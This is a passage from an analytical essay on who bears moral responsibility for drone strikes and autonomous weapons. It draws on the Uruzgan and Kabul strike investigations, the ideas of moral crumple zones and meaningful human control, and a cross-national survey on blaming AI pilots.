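The military also plans to bring its scattered drone efforts together under a single headquarters, with initial operations due by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. One early task is to direct the services on career fields for robotics. The Air Force took a decade to settle this for its drone pilots.

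Some commitments are unwritten. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

### Uruzgan, 2010

Two strikes show how the armed forces have assigned responsibility when humans chose the target. Alexander Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* reconstructs one of them, in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. American special forces and Afghan troops had landed near a village to look for a Taliban explosives factory, and intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were preparing to attack them. The troops' attack controller, working with a gunship overhead, noticed three vehicles heading towards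 the village. A Predator drone crew then watched the vehicles for almost four hours.

The vehicles soon drove away from the village, and the crew took this as an attempt to outflank the troops. They reported a scuffle as the possible use of human shields, and the pilot took the passengers' prayers as proof that they were the enemy. The crew and the screeners in Florida also thought they had seen three rifles. The crew disputed the screeners' report of children, and after some discussion the children were described as "adolescents", who had less protection under the rules of engagement.

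The ground force commander authorized an attack, and two helicopters destroyed the vehicles 21 kilometres from the village. The passengers were unarmed civilians from the Hazara ethnic group, which the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety. US investigators concluded that as many as 16 people had died, while most early news reports gave the death toll as 27.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the first investigation, identified four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision and poorly defined terms. He criticized the crew for a bias towards using force and for failing to pass on assessments accurately. Brigadier General Robert Otto then investigated the crew separately. He agreed with McHale about the main events but thought McHale had exaggerated the crew's part, given everything else that had gone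 wrong. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, gave six officers letters of reprimand or admonishment. These letters can damage a career, but they are administrative measures, not criminal punishments.

The two generals therefore agreed on what had happened but divided responsibility for it differently. This is good evidence for the descriptive part of Noorman's thesis, that people negotiate who counts as responsible. It does not show that the outcome of such a negotiation is right, since McHale and Otto each gave reasons, and one of them may have judged the crew's contribution more accurately.

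The public can follow this disagreement only because the American Civil Liberties Union and others obtained the documents through freedom of information requests. Holder says no other US drone operation had become public in such detail. He attributes this partly to the fact that the operation took place on a conventional battlefield and was not a targeted killing.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had followed a Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack for the local branch of Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's movements that day.

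Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that November that he had found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of law. The video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this would have been easy to miss at the time. He recommended ways to challenge a strike team's assumptions, share information better and check for civilians, and he left discipline to the commanders. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' recommendations, which included improvements to procedure but no punishments.

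In both the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, people who expected an enemy interpreted ambiguous behaviour as confirmation, and information that might have corrected them did not change the decision. After Uruzgan, McHale named a crew and a commander among the causes and McChrystal penalized officers, but after Kabul the Pentagon treated the strike as a failure of process for which nobody deserved punishment.

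The leniency may have been fair. Days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, and the team was trying to prevent another attack. If each person acted reasonably on the information available, punishing one as an example would repeat the unfairness that Matthias and Sparrow want to avoid. Talbert and Wolfendale reject this kind of defence in general. They argue that calling civilian deaths in US drone campaigns "honest errors" excuses people who deserve blame, partly because military practices distort what members of the military know. On their view, someone who helps to maintain those practices can't fully excuse a mistake by citing the resulting ignorance.

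Humans approved both strikes, under rules on who could do so, and investigators were able to trace the errors. Neither strike involved a machine that learned or chose its own target. Requiring human approval, which Sparrow thought would avoid the problem for a time, therefore ensures that someone made the decision but not that anyone will face consequences for it. Written rules can require an investigation but still let commanders decide what follows from it. Two cases are too few to show whether commanders have become more lenient.

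The Pentagon has continued to write rules, including department-wide instructions on preventing and responding to civilian harm, issued in December 2023, as Myers (2023) reported in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. Their effect depends on whether anyone has the job of carrying them out. In his letter of June 2026, Gallego asked Hegseth whether any staff were dedicated to this work at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was working to field autonomous weapons.

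## Does the argument survive its strongest objections?

The strongest objections to Noorman's argument come from writers who were addressing other questions. Philosophers writing on responsibility gaps usually have Matthias or Sparrow in mind, and other critics were studying accidents or international norms. The nearest thing to direct criticism is a remark in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which lists Noorman among writers on computers and robots who had not yet used what philosophers of free will have learned about control. But the objections all apply to Noorman's argument, because people could negotiate responsibility just as Noorman describes and still end up with a bad result.

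### Blaming the person nearest the machine

People can follow a practice faithfully and still blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after analysing several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for what an automated system did, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's work from EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

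Two crashes in 2016 show how companies try to settle such questions. In February one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted part of the responsibility. In May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man inside the Tesla. Tesla expressed sympathy but said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that Tesla also promised better sensors, and so in a way admitted that its product may have helped to cause the death. The dead man could not dispute the company's account. In an armed force, too, generals and manufacturers usually have more influence over the rules than the operator who will take the blame.

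The idea of a crumple zone makes sense only if a community can be wrong about who is responsible. This counts heavily against the strong reading of Noorman's thesis, because if practices settled who is responsible, nobody who followed them could misattribute responsibility. A defender might answer, with Strawson, that practices of blame contain their own excuses, so an operator can protest in terms that colleagues already accept. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that much of the dispute over responsibility gaps repeats the older dispute about how much attitudes such as resentment should count in a theory of responsibility. But if a community no longer accepts "I had no time to object", the operator has nothing left to appeal to. The modest reading avoids this difficulty because it allows that people may close a gap unjustly.

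Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offer the best reply, because they specify what must be true before anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Campaigners such as the group Article 36 had demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but policy makers and engineers had no detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on ordinary actions. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people control an action if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the way its users decide, and derive two conditions it must meet.

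Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The weapon must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children near the target. The weapon must then detect children when, and only when, they are present, and hold its fire when it detects them. It must do this reliably in a wide range of situations, including ones not covered in testing. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

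The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use. The commander accepts this duty but, for lack of training, overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody means any harm and the rules name someone to answer for the weapon's use.

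Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test these conditions on a proposal that closely resembles a responsibility practice. Roorda had argued that autonomous weapons remain under human control if commanders follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets, even when nobody approves the individual attack. They agree that control does not require someone to be present at the moment of attack, and that social and legal rules help to determine who controls an outcome, but they doubt that the current rules are enough. A procedure can require people to make judgments without making them capable of doing so. Before using such a weapon, for example, a general would have to judge whether it could obey the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could take over its software.

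This reply saves the modest reading by adding a standard that a good practice must meet. It doesn't fully remove Matthias's difficulty, because an officer can satisfy the tracing condition without being able to foresee a learning weapon's next mistake. People can also disagree about whose reasons a weapon should track. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (October 2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

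Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns them responsibility. To decide what is fair, Smith adapts John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and asks which rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would hold. They would not excuse generals, politicians and contractors, because they might turn out to be the lieutenant launching the weapon, and they would not excuse the lieutenant, because they might have to answer for the lieutenant's choices.

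Smith, who has taught military ethics to officers and midshipmen, also describes the computer simulations that defence consultants use to try out tactics. These simulations, which indirectly influence what the armed forces buy, contained no civilians. An investigation of the operator alone would miss the people who left civilians out of the simulations.

### Agreeing in advance to take the blame

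Blame may also be fairer if the person has agreed to accept it. *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, is about the demands for responsibility that others can legitimately make. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's premise that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they say Sparrow overlooked "blank check" responsibility. They think a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do, even if nothing else connected that person to the robots' actions. In return, the person would enjoy the prestige of the office.

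An agreement to take the blame would avoid the worst feature of a moral crumple zone, because the person who signs it is senior, chose the role and benefits from it. It would also give that person a strong reason to keep unreliable weapons out of use. But consent can make it fair to impose a burden on someone without making them guilty. If a man promised to serve the prison sentence for any murder his brother committed, and the brother then murdered someone, the man would still not be a murderer. Likewise, signing the agreement does not obviously make anyone a war criminal.

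What the person knew may matter more than what they signed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Nyholm makes a similar point about a dangerous device that runs on a randomizing algorithm. If you choose to use it knowing you can't predict or control it, you can be responsible for any harm it does. Unpredictability alone is therefore no excuse, which weakens Matthias's argument considerably. However, the wrong in such cases is taking the risk, and some risks are reasonable. If an army tested a weapon carefully and found that it killed fewer civilians than human crews did, the officer who approved it might have done nothing wrong, even if it later killed some.

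Nyholm wrote mainly against Sparrow and others who, in Nyholm's view, attribute too much independence to robots. Military robots and automated cars follow rules, pursue goals that people set and defer to people who can stop them, but they can't defend their actions or respond to criticism. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary.

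Similarly, officers set a military robot's goals and stop using it if they are dissatisfied, while engineers update it to suit the officers. Nyholm thinks the hard question is which of these people is most responsible. He would answer it by asking who supervises the robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter, likewise argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap.

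The bank robbery comparison fits a Reaper, whose crew can refuse to fire, better than it fits the bomber in Sparrow's example. An adult standing next to the child can prevent a shooting, but officers who withdraw a robot after it has performed badly can control only what happens next. Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots, and leaves those cases for separate treatment. Sparrow's bomber is arguably one of those cases.

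De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that even where people keep control, Nyholm's questions may point to different people. One person may be able to stop a car, while another can update it and a third is best placed to observe it. If the owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer's software chooses the route, the owner and the manufacturer are not obviously working together, and it is unclear how to divide the blame between them.

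Nyholm thinks this is less of a problem in the military, where the people involved more clearly share a task. The Uruzgan investigations suggest that dividing blame is only somewhat easier there, since the two generals still divided it differently. The people involved also include private contractors outside the chain of command, who supply and update software.

An armed force could try to avoid these disputes by making commanders answer for everything their robots do. De Jong reports three problems that John Danaher found with such rules in a 2016 article:

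- A strict rule may punish a commander more than people think is deserved. If courts relax it, the blame may be too small for the harm.
- Fear of blame may discourage people from developing useful robots. Sparrow would presumably welcome this effect where the robots are weapons.
- The rule needs someone in command, and the networks of firms that develop automated technology often have no clear hierarchy.

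The most serious of these objections to Noorman's argument is that punishment may not match what people deserve. Even if an armed force announces a clear rule and every officer knows it in advance, people may still find the result unfair.

### Norms that nobody debated

Practices can also make people less demanding. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that developing, testing and using autonomous weapons can change what counts as acceptable before any public debate. They criticize a tradition in international relations that explains norms mainly as the outcome of open discussion. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well in an organization. For example, an air force that judges its weapons by speed and efficiency may gradually come to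 treat the fastest procedure as the proper one.

Human control could change in this way. Bode and Huelss cite the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey's levels of supervision. At the most demanding level, people deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack. At a lower level, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. Lower still, the program selects the target and people have a limited time to veto it. An armed force could describe all of these as human control. If operators spend years with only a few seconds to object, that may come to seem normal. Bode and Huelss expect practice to decide much of what "meaningful" control means. This threatens the reply to Elish's objection, because the people who apply the standard may lower it as they get used to the weapons. However, what tracking and tracing require does not depend on military habits, so outsiders can still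 use them to criticize what has become normal.

In the period that Bode and Huelss describe, testing moved faster than diplomacy. Countries began informal expert talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, and a formal group first met in November 2017. By then 22 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban, up from nine two years earlier, but none of the main developers was among them. The US Department of Defense had announced a successful test of a swarm of 103 small drones that January. Engineers were not waiting for a treaty, but this doesn't show that standards of acceptable conduct had already changed, and Bode and Huelss present their article as the outline of a research programme.

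Events since then partly fit their account. Maven became a permanent program while experts still disagreed about whether the Pentagon's directive should cover such software. But the Senate committee's vote on human judgment shows that public institutions can still respond, even if late.

Noorman can accept most of this because she uses "negotiate" so broadly. Her concept even helps explain how a budget or a test schedule can change who is held responsible for a strike. But negotiating normally means bargaining knowingly with someone, and the people who live under the drones take no part in weapons tests. In *Technology and Society*, Johnson and Noorman advise discussing responsibility early, but that would help only if outsiders knew what engineers were building, which secrecy often prevents.

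### The wish to punish someone

Danaher's 2016 article also introduced the "retribution gap". If people want to punish someone whenever an agent causes harm, but neither the robot nor any human deserves punishment, there is no one they can rightly punish. They may then blame the wrong person, or lose trust in the law when courts refuse to punish anyone.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested for this reaction using a version of Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307, after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Participants read that a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some were told that the pilot was Woods, an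 experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible for the deaths.

Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible for sending the AI. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

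| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. In effect, participants moved some responsibility from the pilot to the general when the pilot was a machine, but they still held the general less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. They also rated the AI's responsibility above the middle of the scale on average, though not significantly so in Japan. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants mostly did not.

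Kneer and Christen were testing claims by Sparrow and Danaher, but their results also bear on Noorman's descriptive thesis. People still hold humans responsible when a machine acts on its own, and they readily redistribute responsibility among those involved. The study does not show that the general deserved any of that responsibility. It also does not show a responsibility practice at work, since the participants were strangers judging a short story alone, without rules to apply or colleagues to argue with.

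The evidence for a retribution gap is weaker than Kneer and Christen suggest, because they asked about responsibility but not whether anyone should be punished. Participants in their study also blamed the general more when the pilot was an AI, which is evidence against their claim that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. They acknowledge other limits, including their use of a single story and three rich, democratic countries.

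The participants' willingness to blame the machine should worry Noorman more than the lack of evidence about punishment. A manufacturer or an army could exploit that willingness to draw attention away from its own decisions, while Noorman and Johnson want humans to remain responsible for what artificial agents do. Directive 3000.09 and similar rules can specify who is accountable, but the public may still accept the excuse that the AI did it.

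If people do want punishment, the best reply is to offer them other forms of accountability where punishment would be unfair. Smith suggests separating these forms. The company that designed a weapon might have to compensate victims, the commander's career might suffer, and courts could reserve criminal charges for others. Relatives might receive an explanation, money and an apology even if nobody went to prison. This would probably not satisfy everyone who wanted someone punished for the Kabul strike.

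Danaher later argued that people need not close every responsibility gap, and the wish to punish may weaken as autonomous machines become common. Kneer and Christen warn that this could go too far, because people who get used to harms for which nobody deserves punishment may stop demanding punishment for people who deserve it.
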